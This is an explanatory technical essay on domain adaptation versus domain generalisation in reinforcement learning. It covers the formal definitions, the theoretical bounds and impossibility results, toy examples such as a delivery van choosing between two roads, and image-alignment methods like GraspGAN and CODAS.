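# Domain adaptation and domain generalisation in reinforcement learning: what can be learned when the target environment is unknown

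## What separates domain adaptation from domain generalisation

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which an agent, such as a robot's control program, learns by trial and error how to act. At each step the agent takes an action and receives a numerical reward, and the environment moves to a new state. The environment's dynamics are the probabilities with which actions lead from one state to the next. The agent's policy is the rule, now usually a neural network, for choosing actions from what it observes, which may be the full state or only a camera image of it. Training adjusts the policy to increase the return, which is the total reward the agent collects in an episode.

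A policy that earns a high return where it trained may earn very little elsewhere. A robot arm that learned to push boxes in a simulator, for example, has to cope with real friction, real lighting and a camera mounted two centimetres too low. Domain adaptation and domain generalisation both address this difference between the source domain, where the policy trains, and the target domain, where people will use and evaluate it. In domain adaptation, developers use some data from the target to fit the policy to that particular target. In domain generalisation, they try to train a policy that will work in the target without any such data, often because nobody knows yet what the target will be.

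### Training contexts and test contexts

The standard model of a single environment is the Markov decision process, which consists of a set of states, a set of actions, a reward function, the dynamics, and a distribution over starting states. Researchers need a model of a whole family of environments to describe training in some and testing in others, and they usually use the contextual Markov decision process. It adds one variable, the context, which determines which environment in the family the agent faces.

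*A Survey of Zero-shot Generalisation in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Kirk, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) gives the formulation that this field now relies on. A context $c$ is drawn from a distribution $p(c)$ at the start of each episode and stays the same throughout. It can alter the starting states, the dynamics, the rewards and what the agent observes, but the set of actions is the same in all contexts. In a video game, the context might be the random seed that generates a level. In a physics simulator, it might be a list of masses and friction coefficients. In one of the survey's own examples, each medical patient is a context, because people react differently to the same treatment. The agent may or may not be able to see the context directly.

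The developers train in a set of contexts $C_{\text{train}}$ and want a high return in another set, $C_{\text{test}}$. Writing $\mathcal{R}(\pi, \mathcal{M}_c)$ for the expected return of policy $\pi$ in the environment with context $c$, the objective is

$$J(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{c \sim p(c \mid C_{\text{test}})}\big[\mathcal{R}(\pi, \mathcal{M}_c)\big],$$

that is, the average return over the test contexts. The difficulty is that the policy has to come entirely from interaction with $C_{\text{train}}$. In Procgen, a suite of computer-generated games, the usual training set is 200 levels of a game and the test set is every level the generator can produce.

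Many papers also report the generalisation gap, which is the average return in the training contexts minus the average return in the test contexts. A small gap can be a good sign, but a policy can also have one because it performs poorly everywhere. Suppose one policy collects 90 points in training and 70 in testing, while another never moves the arm and collects 5 in both. The first has a gap of 20 and the second a gap of zero. Kirk and colleagues make the same point about a policy that acts at random, and add that the gap misleads when the rewards in the two sets are on different scales. They recommend judging methods by test return first, and reserving the gap for breaking ties or for users who care most that performance in deployment matches performance in training.

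These definitions do not tie the test contexts to the training contexts, and a toy example in *Contextual Intelligence The Next Leap for Reinforcement Learning* (Biedenkapp, 2026) shows how much this matters. There is one state, the action is 0 or 1, and the context, which the agent cannot see, is also 0 or 1. The reward is 1 if the action differs from the context and 0 if they match. A policy that picks action 1 with probability $p$ therefore has an expected reward of $p$ in context 0 and $1-p$ in context 1, so any improvement in one context lowers the reward in the other by the same amount. Biedenkapp uses the example to warn against training on a careless mixture of contexts, and concedes that it exaggerates the problem.

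The same example shows that it matters both whether developers have target data and what kind they have. Training only in context 0 drives $p$ to 1, which gives a perfect return in training and zero return in context 1. A better algorithm would not help, because the training data contain no information about context 1. A single trial there with reward feedback would be enough, since the agent would find that action 1 earns no reward and could switch. A photograph of the target would not help here, because the two contexts look identical.

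Generalising across real families of environments is easier than across this one, but only because some structure carries over from training to testing. Kirk and colleagues think it is almost certainly impossible to prove any guarantee of generalisation from the contextual model alone. Every method has to add its own assumption about what stays the same.

### What developers may see of the target, and when

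Target data comes in grades. The poorest is a pile of unlabelled images: what the target looks like, with no record of actions or rewards. Transitions are richer, since each one records an observation, an action and what came next. Rewarded trials are richest of all. Timing matters too, because data that arrives after deployment cannot help the policy on its first attempt. Sorted by grade and timing, the common settings come out like this:

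| Setting | Target data before deployment | Target data after deployment |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | Rewarded trials in any number, since training and use share one environment | More of the same, if training goes on |
| Domain adaptation from images | Unlabelled images | None needed |
| Domain adaptation from transitions | Transitions or demonstrations without rewards | None needed |
| Domain adaptation from rewarded data | Usually a small set of rewarded transitions | None needed |
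| Fine-tuning | None needed | Rewarded trials |
| Test-time adaptation | None | Images and transitions without rewards, as they arrive |
| Domain generalisation | None | None for training; the policy only takes in the episode it is acting in |

Recent work on adaptation falls into several of these rows. *Efficient Cross-Domain Offline Reinforcement Learning with Dynamics- and Value-Aligned Data Filtering* (2025) assumes a small dataset of target transitions with rewards and a far larger source dataset, with the two domains differing only in their dynamics. *Bridging Dynamics Gaps via Diffusion Schrödinger Bridge for Cross-Domain Reinforcement Learning* (2026) also assumes a small target dataset, but without rewards. *Domain Adaptation with Adaptive Imagination for Visual Reinforcement Learning* (Park and Lee, 2026) uses a few recorded camera sequences with the corresponding actions, and no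 further contact with the target. The amount of target data required has become very small, but these methods all still need some.

Fine-tuning and test-time adaptation both begin after the policy is deployed, but only fine-tuning uses a reward. Hansen, Jangir and colleagues (2020) point out in *Self-Supervised Policy Adaptation during Deployment* that a reward function is fairly easy to write for a simulator, where the program knows every object's position, but can take a good deal of engineering in the deployment environment. Their method therefore keeps training the policy's visual features using only observations and actions.

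*Learning to Generalize* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2018) gives the clearest definition of domain generalisation in reinforcement learning. The task stays the same while the environment changes, and the agent must keep earning reward with a policy that is fixed after training, without any trials in the target environment, rewarded or unrewarded. Li and colleagues call the problem supervised domain adaptation if the agent has rewarded trials in the target, and unsupervised domain adaptation if the trials are unrewarded. Their method simulates the change of domain during training by holding back some source domains.

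Kirk and colleagues make the same distinction. They study zero-shot transfer, which means using a trained policy in a new environment with no further training there. Because this allows no data from the test environments, their survey excludes domain adaptation and much of meta-reinforcement learning, where an agent learns how to learn quickly from a few trials in each new environment. They do include policies with a memory, which can adjust to what happens within a single episode.

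"None" in the bottom row also rules out using target scores to choose training settings. Training a neural network involves dozens of choices, such as the learning rate, the size of the network and when to stop. A developer who makes them by comparing scores in the target environment has used rewarded target trials, even if the training algorithm never did. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz (2020), in *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization*, found that papers on image classification often did not say how they had made these choices, so the test data may have guided them. They call selection on the test domain an "oracle" method and do not accept it as valid benchmarking. In their view, a domain generalisation algorithm without a rule for choosing its own settings is incomplete. The same reasoning applies to reinforcement learning, where results are, if anything, more sensitive to such settings.

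### Loose names

The literature uses these terms less consistently than the table does. *DARLA* (Higgins, Pal and colleagues, 2017) describes an agent that learns a visual representation from source images, learns to act using that representation, and then enters the target without retraining. Training uses no target data, so this is generalisation by the definitions above, but *DARLA* calls it "zero-shot domain adaptation". *DADP* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) likewise uses "domain adaptive" and "zero-shot adaptation" to describe policies that perform well under dynamics absent from training. *DADiff* (2026) classes domain randomisation, which is training in a simulator whose appearance or physics varies at random, as domain adaptation.

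The two terms are confusing partly because people define them by different criteria. In *A Survey on Deep Reinforcement Learning-based Approaches for Adaptation and Generalization*, Yadav, Mishra and colleagues (2022) complain that researchers rarely distinguish them clearly, but their own definitions overlap. In domain adaptation, the task is the same but the distribution of inputs differs, while in domain generalisation, the target does not appear in training. The first definition is about how the domains differ and the second is about what the developers have seen, so a policy that goes from a simulator to an unseen warehouse satisfies both.

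Test-time adaptation is hard to classify. Park and Lee count it as domain adaptation, which in their usage may happen before deployment or at test time. Xiao and Snoek (2024), in *Beyond Model Adaptation at Test Time*, a survey of mostly visual methods, give it a separate category, because a developer who plans to adapt on arrival need not have any target samples during training. Hansen and colleagues describe their own method as generalising to changes that nobody could anticipate, although it learns from the target throughout deployment. Each of these choices is defensible, but because usage varies, a paper's title is a poor guide to its setting and its list of datasets is a much better one.

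### New levels and new domains

An environment can be new to a policy in two ways. A fresh Procgen level is new, but it comes from the same generator as the training levels. A real robot is new to a policy trained in simulation, and no random seed would have made the simulator produce it. Kirk and colleagues distinguish these cases and note that "domain generalisation" often refers to the second, in which training and test environments do not share an underlying distribution. In this strict sense, high returns on fresh levels from a familiar generator are evidence of generalisation, but not of domain generalisation.

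Whether an environment counts as new in the strict sense depends on the training as well as on the environment. Hamed, Naik and colleagues (2026) illustrate this in *Rethinking the Suitability of Reinforcement Learning Algorithms Under Practical Transfer Constraints*, with experiments on simulated control tasks. They train policies on five ranges of physical parameters, from a single nominal setting to a very wide range, and test them all on the same set of contexts with shifted physics. These contexts lie outside the two narrowest ranges, partly outside the middle one and inside the two widest, so they are new to some policies but not to others.

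The term "domain generalisation" developed in image recognition, and Hansen and colleagues remark that work under that name assumes the domains themselves have a common source. Photographs and sketches, for example, have different distributions, but both are treated as draws from a larger pool of possible domains. *Generalizing to Unseen Domains* (Wang, Lan and colleagues, 2021) describes theory that uses this assumption to bound the error in estimating average performance over the pool. Estimating the average is reasonable if targets really are random draws, but it gives little information about any particular target. Nobody can check the assumption for a robot that will work in a building that does not exist yet.

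Generalisation methods carry no guarantee. Park and Lee explain that when the target is unknown, the training domains may not vary in the ways that will matter, and that performance may drop sharply if they don't.

### How adaptation fails without target data

Many adaptation methods, by contrast, cannot run without a sample of the target, because they compute an average over target data. For example, Park and Lee's method trains a classifier to tell source trajectories from trajectories that a network has inferred from target images. Without target images, half of the classifier's training data is missing, so it cannot be trained.

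A developer who has no data from the target can supply a stand-in, such as footage from a similar building or a second simulator that seems more realistic than the first. The algorithm then runs and the losses go down, but the resulting policy is fitted to the stand-in, and the training curves can't be used to tell whether the stand-in resembles the real target. This failure is more dangerous than having a method that cannot run, because a developer would discover that problem before deployment.

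The results in *Generalizable Domain Adaptation for Sim-and-Real Policy Co-Training* (2025) give a rough idea of how much performance can be lost. Policies trained jointly on source and target data for three manipulation tasks succeeded on average in 71% of attempts in the target, but in only 28% when the target scenarios fell outside the distribution of the data. Success fell from 70% to 6% when source and target differed in camera viewpoint, and from 73% to 51% when they differed in texture. The sampled target was the right one and only the scenarios were new, so this is not quite the stand-in case, but it does show how closely a policy can fit the recorded part of a target. The source data still helped, because policies trained on the target data alone never succeeded in the new scenarios.

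Adaptation is still useful where target data exists. Park and Lee report that earlier adaptation methods outperformed both domain randomisation and domain generalisation when they had enough target data, but that their performance dropped markedly when they had less. An adapted policy can correct for differences that nobody anticipated, because the target data reflects them.

### Why require zero-shot transfer at all

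Target data is useful, but researchers sometimes have to work without it. Higgins and colleagues note that it may be expensive or difficult to obtain, and that the target may not be known in advance. Kirk and colleagues give two further reasons for studying the problem without target data, and both apply even when the target is accessible.

One reason to study zero-shot transfer is that current deep reinforcement learning is often too slow and too unsafe for training on site. A policy that needs millions of trials, many of them failures, has to get most of its training in simulation or from recorded data. Even if it continues learning after deployment, it must already perform reasonably well to be safe to switch on. Kirk and colleagues acknowledge that developers will often be able to relax the zero-shot rule, for example by using unlabelled samples from the target or a description of it.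 They regard a policy that transfers without such help as a base to build on.

The other reason is that each update to a policy may mean checking it again. Where mistakes have serious consequences, someone will want to verify or audit a policy before it goes into use, and that work is expensive. Hansen and colleagues argue instead that a policy should keep learning in its new surroundings, because otherwise human experts have to foresee every change, which becomes less realistic as the places of use become more varied. Yet their method alters the network at every time step of deployment, so the policy in use would soon differ from the one an auditor approved.

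## Why the theory of adaptation needs a sample from the target

Much of the theory behind domain adaptation starts from a theorem about classifiers that sort inputs into two classes. *A theory of learning from different domains* (Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues, 2010) asks when a classifier trained on labelled source examples will also work in the target. In one of its examples, a spam filter trained on a large collection of emails that existing users have marked as spam or not has to work for a new user who receives different mail. The paper gives an upper bound on the target error. The bound has four terms, and only the first can be measured without data from the target.

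### The bound

Take a class $H$ of classifiers. With probability at least $1-\delta$ over the samples, every classifier $h$ in $H$ satisfies

$$\varepsilon_T(h) \le \varepsilon_S(h) + \tfrac{1}{2}\,\hat d_{H\Delta H} + 4\sqrt{\frac{2d\log(2m') + \log(2/\delta)}{m'}} + \lambda .$$

The left side is the target error, the share of target inputs that $h$ gets wrong, and $\varepsilon_S(h)$ is the same share for the source. The next term is half the divergence between the two domains, estimated from $m'$ unlabelled inputs from each. The square root term accounts for the use of finite samples, and $d$ in it is the VC dimension of $H$, a standard measure of how flexible a class of classifiers is. The last term, $\lambda$, is the smallest sum of source and target error that any single classifier in $H$ achieves.

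The divergence measures only the differences between the domains that matter for classification. Any two classifiers in $H$ disagree on some region of inputs, and source inputs may fall in that region more or less often than target inputs do. The divergence is twice the largest such difference in frequency over all pairs of classifiers.

To prove the bound, let $h^*$ be the best joint classifier. The target error of $h$ is at most the target error of $h^*$ plus the rate at which $h$ and $h^*$ disagree in the target. That rate exceeds their rate of disagreement in the source by at most half the divergence, and the source rate is at most the sum of their source errors. The target error of $h$ is therefore at most its source error plus half the divergence plus $\lambda$, the sum of the source and target errors of $h^*$.

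Ben-David and colleagues estimate the divergence by training a second classifier, called a discriminator, to tell source inputs (labelled 0) from target inputs (labelled 1). If the best discriminator is wrong on a fraction $e_S$ of the source inputs and $e_T$ of the target inputs, half the divergence is $1-(e_S+e_T)$. If the best discriminator can only guess, it is wrong half the time on each, so the divergence is zero.

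Suppose the source error is 0.05, and ignore the sampling term. If the best discriminator is wrong 45% of the time on each domain, half the divergence is $1-0.9=0.1$ and the target error is at most $0.15+\lambda$. If it is wrong only 10% of the time, half the divergence is 0.8 and the bound is $0.85+\lambda$, which is too loose to be useful because tossing a coin gives an error of 0.5.

These figures make the bound look slightly better than it is. The discriminator must be the best one in a class built from the disagreements between pairs of classifiers in $H$, and finding it is usually computationally intractable. Developers train an approximate one instead, and a poor discriminator makes the domains look closer than they are. The sampling term can also be large. For a VC dimension of 10 and 95% confidence, it is about 0.57 with ten thousand inputs from each domain and about 0.07 with a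 million. For large neural networks, the bound is more useful for identifying which quantities must be small than for certifying a particular classifier.

Without target inputs, developers can't train the discriminator, so they can't estimate the divergence or train features to reduce it. $\lambda$ is even harder to estimate, because it includes an error rate in the target, which can't be measured without target labels. Developers who have only unlabelled target images, however many, have to assume that $\lambda$ is small.

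Bounds for domain generalisation have the same difficulty. *Robust Domain Generalization under Divergent Marginal and Conditional Distributions* (2026) derives a bound for an arbitrary unseen target, and most of its terms can be measured on the source domains. The last term is the distance between the target and a mixture of the sources, which cannot be measured until the target is available.

### Two roads

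The same problem arises in control, even with a single decision. Suppose an agent must send a delivery van down either a short road or a long one. In the source, both roads are open, and the reward is 10 for the short road and 6 for the long one. In target A the short road is blocked, and in target B the long one is. Choosing a blocked road gives a reward of 0. We assume the van can't turn back, since that would be adapting after deployment.

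| Policy | Source | Target A: short road blocked | Target B: long road blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always short, as learned in the source | 10 | 0 | 10 |
| Always long, as adapted to A | 6 | 6 | 0 |
| Short with probability 3/8 | 7.5 | 3.75 | 3.75 |

Adapting with data from A raises the return in A from 0 to 6. The adapted policy is also the worst possible policy for B, so if the target is B, adapting to A gives a lower return than not adapting.

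The last row is the best guarantee available without target data. If the van takes the short road with probability $p$, it earns $6(1-p)$ on average in A and $10p$ in B. The smaller of these is largest when the two are equal, at $p=3/8$. More source data would not improve this guarantee, because trips on open roads carry no information about which one will close.

Suppose the developers have records from many towns in which one road was blocked, and 80% of these towns resemble B. Always taking the short road then earns 8 on average, while always taking the long one earns only 1.2. Domain generalisation can therefore exceed 3.75 on average, provided that the new town comes from the same pool as the recorded ones. The van still earns nothing in the 20% of towns that don't resemble B.

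*On the Power of Pre-training for Generalization in RL* (Ye, Chen et al., 2022) distinguishes two standards that the example treats as one. A policy can be near-optimal on average, compared with the best single policy for the whole pool, or near-optimal in each environment, compared with the best policy for that environment. A van told which road was blocked would average 9.2 in the 80% pool. The best fixed policy averages 8, and training cannot close the gap of 1.2.

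Ye and colleagues prove that this happens in general. Using families of environments with opposed optimal actions, they show that every policy fixed in advance falls short of the second standard by a definite amount, which in some families is at least half of the highest possible return. Their algorithm can meet the first standard to within a tolerance of $\epsilon$. The number of training environments it needs is proportional to $1/\epsilon^2$ times a term for the complexity of the policy class, much as in ordinary supervised learning. This guarantee holds only if the test environment comes from the same distribution as the training environments.

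Where a large loss would be intolerable, they recommend looking for a training environment close to the target rather than training on a diverse set of environments. Finding a close environment requires some knowledge of the target.

### Why target images may not be enough

A photograph of the barrier would be enough for the van, but *Impossibility Theorems for Domain Adaptation* (Ben-David, Luu and colleagues, 2010) showed that unlabelled target data is not guaranteed to be enough in general. The paper considered a learner with labelled source examples and unlabelled target inputs, and three assumptions that might help it: that the divergence is small, that $\lambda$ is small, and that the same input has the same correct label in both domains. Much of the adaptation literature relies on the third assumption, known as covariate shift.

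A small divergence and a small $\lambda$ are together sufficient for adaptation, even if the learner only minimises its source error. If only one of them is small, no algorithm is guaranteed to adapt successfully, even under covariate shift.

One of their constructions places inputs at finely spaced points along a line. The source contains only the odd-numbered points, all labelled 0, and the target contains only the even-numbered ones. Each classifier considered predicts 1 below some cut-off and 0 above it. A single cut-off can't separate the odd points from the even ones, so the divergence between the domains is tiny. Covariate shift holds trivially, because no point occurs in both domains. But the even points might all be labelled 0 or all be labelled 1, and the learner receives the same data in either case. The error rates of any classifier it produces add up to 1 across the two cases,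 so in at least one of them the classifier does no better than random guessing.

The other theorem, in which $\lambda$ is small and the divergence is large, builds on a pair of examples that also cast doubt on reweighting, a popular remedy that gives more weight to the source examples that resemble target inputs. Suppose source inputs are spread evenly from 0 to 1, with the label 1 everywhere except between 0.7 and 0.9, where it is 0. All target inputs lie between 0.9 and 1. A classifier that predicts 1 below a cut-off and 0 above it does best on the source with a cut-off of 0.7, so it predicts 0 for every target input. Reweighting moves the cut-off and makes it predict 1 for them instead. This reduces the target error from 100% to zero if the target labels are 1, but raises it from zero to 100% if they are 0. The learner cannot tell which case it is in from the labelled source sample and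 the unlabelled target sample.

In *On Learning Invariant Representation for Domain Adaptation*, Zhao, Tachet des Combes and colleagues (2019) found a related failure in methods that reduce the divergence by learning features with the same distribution in both domains. Many image-based methods do this by training the features so that a discriminator cannot classify them by domain. In the paper's counterexample, source inputs lie between −1 and 0, and the correct label is 1 in the upper half of that range. Target inputs lie between 1 and 2, and the correct label is 1 in the lower half. The simple rule of predicting 1 between −½ and 1½ is correct in both domains.

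Shifting the source up by 1 and the target down by 1 spreads both evenly over the range from 0 to 1, so no discriminator can tell them apart. But the two domains now require opposite labels at every point, so the source and target errors of any classifier add up to exactly 1. A classifier with perfect source accuracy is always wrong in the target. The bound still holds because the shift has raised $\lambda$ from 0 to 1. A developer without target labels would see zero divergence and zero source error, and would have no sign that anything was wrong.

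The van could fail in the same way. Suppose it chooses a road from a camera image, and its developers train the image features to look alike in the source and in target A. The easiest way to do that is to drop the barrier from the features. The source has no barriers, so the return there stays at 10, but in A the van drives into the barrier.

Zhao and colleagues also prove that exact alignment must cause errors when the two domains have different proportions of labels. If 90% of source examples and 50% of target examples are positive, a classifier that uses perfectly aligned features predicts positives equally often in both domains, so its source and target error rates add up to at least 0.4. In their experiments with images of digits, target accuracy peaked in fewer than ten iterations, then declined gradually while source training accuracy kept rising. Finding the peak requires target labels,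 which the method is not supposed to need.

### What changes in control

A classifier has no influence over its next input, but a policy does. Which differences between domains matter therefore depends on where the policy goes. *DADiff* includes a bound that makes this explicit for domains that differ only in their dynamics. Without the intermediate steps that its diffusion model adds, the bound is

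$$\eta_S(\pi)-\eta_T(\pi) \le \frac{\sqrt{2}\,\gamma\, r_{\max}}{(1-\gamma)^2}\;\mathbb{E}_{(s,a)\sim\rho_S^{\pi}}\Big[\sqrt{D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(P_S(\cdot\mid s,a)\,\|\,P_T(\cdot\mid s,a)\big)}\Big].$$

Here $\eta_S$ and $\eta_T$ are the returns of policy $\pi$ in the source and target, with later rewards discounted by a factor $\gamma$ per step, and $r_{\max}$ is the largest possible reward. $P_S$ and $P_T$ are the source and target dynamics, and $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ measures how much they differ after action $a$ in state $s$. The average is over the states and actions that occur when the policy runs in the source.

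A van that always takes the short road never uses the long one, so a barrier on the long road adds nothing to the right-hand side, and the van earns 10 in B as it did in the source. A barrier on the short road makes $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ infinite. Developers can find out from the source alone which states matter for a given policy, but they still need target transitions to know $P_T$ in those states. Once adaptation changes the policy, the new policy visits other states, which the target sample may not cover.

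Small differences also accumulate over an episode. With $\gamma=0.99$ and rewards between 0 and 1, the factor in front of the average is about 14,000, while no policy can have a discounted return above 100. The bound therefore gives no information once the average exceeds about 0.007.

*Why Generalization in RL is Difficult* (Ghosh, Rahme and colleagues, 2021) describes another difference from classification, which appears even if the test environments come from the training distribution. In its example, a robot has to find the otters in a zoo it has never visited. It can look through the windows of every enclosure, which works 95% of the time, or read a hand-drawn map. The map is better in the training zoos, because the robot can learn those maps perfectly, so standard training teaches it to use the map. In new zoos it will misread some maps, and if it misreads more than 5%, looking through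 the windows would have worked better.

The best policy for the training environments may therefore be wrong for other environments, even if it was learned perfectly. Ghosh and colleagues argue that a policy should treat the test environment as unknown and act to do well across all the environments consistent with the training data. They tested this with a task in which an agent guesses the label of a clothing image until it guesses correctly. A standard algorithm learned to keep repeating its first guess. Variants that guessed at random after a mistake, or tried the remaining labels in order of confidence, did equally well in training and better on new images.

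### Guarantees that replace the sample with an assumption

The obvious assumption to try is that the environments are similar. *When Is Generalizable Reinforcement Learning Tractable?* (Malik, Li and Ravikumar, 2021) starts from a classical result, the Simulation Lemma. If rewards differ by at most $\xi_r$ and transition probabilities by at most $\xi_{tr}$ at every step, the return of any policy over $H$ steps differs by at most $H(\xi_r+\xi_{tr})$. On a scale where the highest return is 1, a transition difference of 0.001 alone changes the return by at most 0.1 over a hundred steps. If the difference is 0.01, the bound rises to 1 and the lemma guarantees nothing.

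Malik and colleagues show that finding a policy that does well across a set of similar environments can take a number of queries that grows exponentially with the length of the episode, even when each environment is easy to solve by itself. Their environments have identical dynamics, slightly different rewards and a shared optimal policy from the starting state. The search is hard because the shared route is hidden among all possible routes, and with two actions and fifty steps there are about $10^{15}$ of those. The problem becomes tractable if one policy is near-optimal from every state, not only the starting one, and the environments share deterministic dynamics. Malik and colleagues acknowledge that few practical problems meet these conditions.

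Other recent results assume smoothness. *Out-of-Distribution Generalisation with Sequence Models in Offline Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) assumes that a policy's return differs between two tasks by at most $L$ times the distance between them. The regret on a test task, meaning the return lost relative to the best policy, is then at most the training error plus $2L$ times the distance to the nearest training task. A larger network can reduce the training error, but reducing the distance term requires additional training tasks near the test task. *Zero-Shot Context Generalization in Reinforcement Learning from Few Training Contexts* (2025) makes a similar assumption when it linearises the dynamics and rewards around a training context to generate data for nearby contexts. This assumption is plausible for a slightly heavier robot arm but not for a road that is either open or closed.

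*How Ensembles of Distilled Policies Improve Generalisation in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) instead assumes that a group of symmetries, such as rotations, links the training and test contexts, and derives a performance bound that tightens as the ensemble grows. *Smaller Abstract State Spaces Enable Cross-Scale Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that where no such link exists, as between long division and navigation, no learning algorithm can overcome the resulting error.

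The most general results rest on the same assumption as the 80% figure, that training and test domains come from one pool. Dwork, Hu and Shao (2025), in *How Many Domains Suffice for Domain Generalization?*, study classifiers and require low error on nearly all domains in the pool, not just on average, because a classifier with an average error of 0.25 could be perfect in three quarters of domains and always wrong in the rest. They show that if some classifier in the class does acceptably in every domain, the number of training domains needed grows at most in proportion to the VC dimension, up to logarithmic factors. For control, *Robust Reinforcement Learning for Dynamic Treatment Regimes under Model and Measurement Uncertainty* (2026) gives guarantees on how many sampled patients are needed to learn a prostate cancer treatment policy that generalises to the population they came from.

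In *Rural Readiness*, Dwork, Ghasemi and Hu (2026) drop the assumption that domains come from a single pool and let an adversary choose them. Their example is a diagnostic tool that learns from data-rich hospitals and has to work in a rural population that nobody has sampled. If all the observed hospitals are identical and the rural population is very different, no method can guarantee a low error there. They therefore settle for a relative guarantee that the tool will do about as well in the new population as the worst classifier that the source data has not ruled out. This ensures a low error only when the sources are informative.

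### What source data is worth once target data arrives

Dwork, Ghasemi and Hu prove that, in the worst case, a labelled target sample does not reduce the amount of source data needed unless it is large enough to learn from on its own.

Qu, Shi and colleagues (2024), in *Hybrid Transfer Reinforcement Learning*, prove a counterpart for control, where an agent can experiment in the target and has a dataset from a source with different dynamics. With $S$ states, $A$ actions and episodes of $H$ steps, the agent may need on the order of $H^3SA/\varepsilon^2$ target samples to find a policy within $\varepsilon$ of optimal, even if the two domains are close. It would need as many with no source data. A similar source provides a good starting policy, but its data can't make the policy more accurate than the difference between the domains allows.

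Source data helps if the agent knows something beforehand about how the source and target differ. Qu and colleagues assume that the dynamics after each action are either identical in both or differ by at least a known amount, so the agent can detect the changed parts and reuse the rest. Wu, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *A Unified Algorithmic Framework for Hybrid Reinforcement Learning in Tabular MDPs*, object that real differences are rarely so clear-cut, and instead assume a known upper limit on the difference. Their algorithm makes two optimistic estimates of each action's value, one from target data alone and one that adds source data with an allowance for the difference, and uses the lower. When the limit is loose, the allowance makes the second estimate the higher one, so the agent learns from the target alone. Wu and colleagues argue, from an earlier result on one-step problems,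 that without some prior knowledge of this kind, no algorithm is guaranteed to do better than learning from the target alone.

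## Methods that align observations with target images

A simulator may reproduce the physics of a robot arm well but render a room that looks nothing like the real one. The task, actions and dynamics are then the same in the source and the target, and only the images differ. Park and Lee make this assumption, and most of the methods in this section rely on it. It simplifies the problem because a policy that succeeds in the simulator already has the right behaviour and only its input needs correcting. Developers can train the policy on simulated images restyled to look like target images, or convert target images into inputs that the source policy already accepts.

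### Translating simulated images

In *Using Simulation and Domain Adaptation to Improve Efficiency of Deep Robotic Grasping*, Bousmalis, Irpan and colleagues (2017) translated simulated images for robot arms that pick objects out of a bin. Their grasp network takes camera images and a proposed gripper motion, and predicts the probability that the grasp will succeed. A simple hand-written controller uses these predictions to steer the arm. The network learns from labelled grasp attempts, so this is supervised learning, but the same image translation works for a policy trained by reinforcement learning.

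Their method, GraspGAN, uses a generative adversarial network, which consists of two networks with opposed objectives. The generator $G$ turns a simulated image $x$ into an adapted image $G(x)$. The discriminator $D$ gives each image a score, which should be 1 for real images and 0 for adapted ones. Its loss is

$$\mathcal{L}_D = \mathbb{E}_{x\sim\text{real}}\big[(D(x)-1)^2\big] + \mathbb{E}_{x\sim\text{sim}}\big[D(G(x))^2\big],$$

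while the generator's loss falls as $D(G(x))$ approaches 1. With only this objective, the generator could produce a realistic picture with the objects in the wrong places, and the simulator's success labels would no longer be correct. Bousmalis and colleagues therefore add losses that penalise large changes to pixels and to the grasp network's internal activations. The generator must also reproduce the simulator's map of which pixels belong to the arm, the tray and the objects. The grasp network then trains on the adapted images with the simulator's labels.

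The first term of $\mathcal{L}_D$ uses target images, which need no labels. Without that term, the discriminator can reach zero loss by scoring every image 0, so it gives the generator no information about what real images look like. The remaining losses encourage the generator to leave the simulated image unchanged, so the grasp network is trained on ordinary simulation.

Bousmalis and colleagues compared grasping networks trained with and without real images, testing each method with 612 real grasps on 36 objects that were absent from training. The network trained only in simulation succeeded in 23.53% of attempts, and randomising the simulator's appearance raised this to 35.95%. GraspGAN reached 63.40% using about 9 million unlabelled real images. A network trained on 939,777 labelled real images, with no simulation, reached 62.75%.

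Collecting these 9 million images took about a million grasp attempts on real robots, roughly half of them random and the rest guided by successive versions of the grasp network. Bousmalis and colleagues selected their best models by accuracy on 94,000 held-out real samples, which requires labels, and they do not say they did otherwise in the comparison without labelled data. By the standard of Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz, choosing models this way counts as using target data.

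Newer translators need far fewer images. Coholich, Wit and colleagues (2026), in *Sim2real Image Translation Enables Viewpoint-Robust Policies from Fixed-Camera Datasets*, used 3,094 real images from about ten minutes of a person moving the robot by remote control. The background is nearly identical in every frame of such a small set, so an ordinary discriminator memorises it and forces the generator to reproduce it in every image. Their discriminator instead receives small, randomly rotated patches from random positions, so it can learn the scene's texture without its layout.

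### Mapping target images to simulator states

Translation requires a simulator that renders images, and training a policy on images can be up to 20 times slower than training it on states such as joint angles and velocities. *Cross-Modal Domain Adaptation for Cost-Efficient Visual Reinforcement Learning* (Chen, Jiang and colleagues, 2021) introduces CODAS, which avoids both problems by training the policy on simulator states and then learning a mapping from target images to those states. In the target environment, the mapping infers a state from the camera image and the policy acts on that state.

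The recorded images are not labelled with their true states, so the mapping is trained to make the distribution of inferred states match that of simulator states. A wrong mapping can also achieve this, because if two states are equally common in the simulator, swapping them leaves the distribution unchanged, much as in the counterexample of Zhao and colleagues. CODAS reduces this risk by comparing whole trajectories, since a swapped state will often produce a movement that never occurs in the simulator. It uses a recurrent network to infer each state from the current image, the previous action and the previous inferred state.

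In Park and Lee's notation, the loss for a trajectory of $T$ steps is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{align}} = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\|o_t-\hat o_t\|^2 + \alpha\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{adv}} .$$

The first term compares each target image $o_t$ with $\hat o_t$, an image that a decoder generates from the inferred state and the previous image. The second term, weighted by $\alpha$, uses a discriminator to compare the inferred trajectories with simulator trajectories. Both terms require target images, so the mapping cannot be trained without them. The developer would still have a good policy, but it takes joint angles and velocities as input and cannot process camera images. GraspGAN without target images still leaves the developer with a network that can process camera images.

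A related approach keeps a policy trained on source images and adjusts how it encodes target images. *Invariance Through Latent Alignment* (2021) does this using observations and the agent's own actions from the target environment, without rewards or true states.

Chen and colleagues tested CODAS with 600 target trajectories per task. On six simulated control tasks, the adapted policies achieved about 85% of their source return on average. On three of four robot-hand tasks, they achieved between 70% and 89%. On the fourth, in which the hand has to carry a ball to a place that changes in every episode, they achieved only 9%, and Chen and colleagues suggest that this task needs a larger dataset. In all these tests, the target images were rendered by the same simulator that supplied the states.

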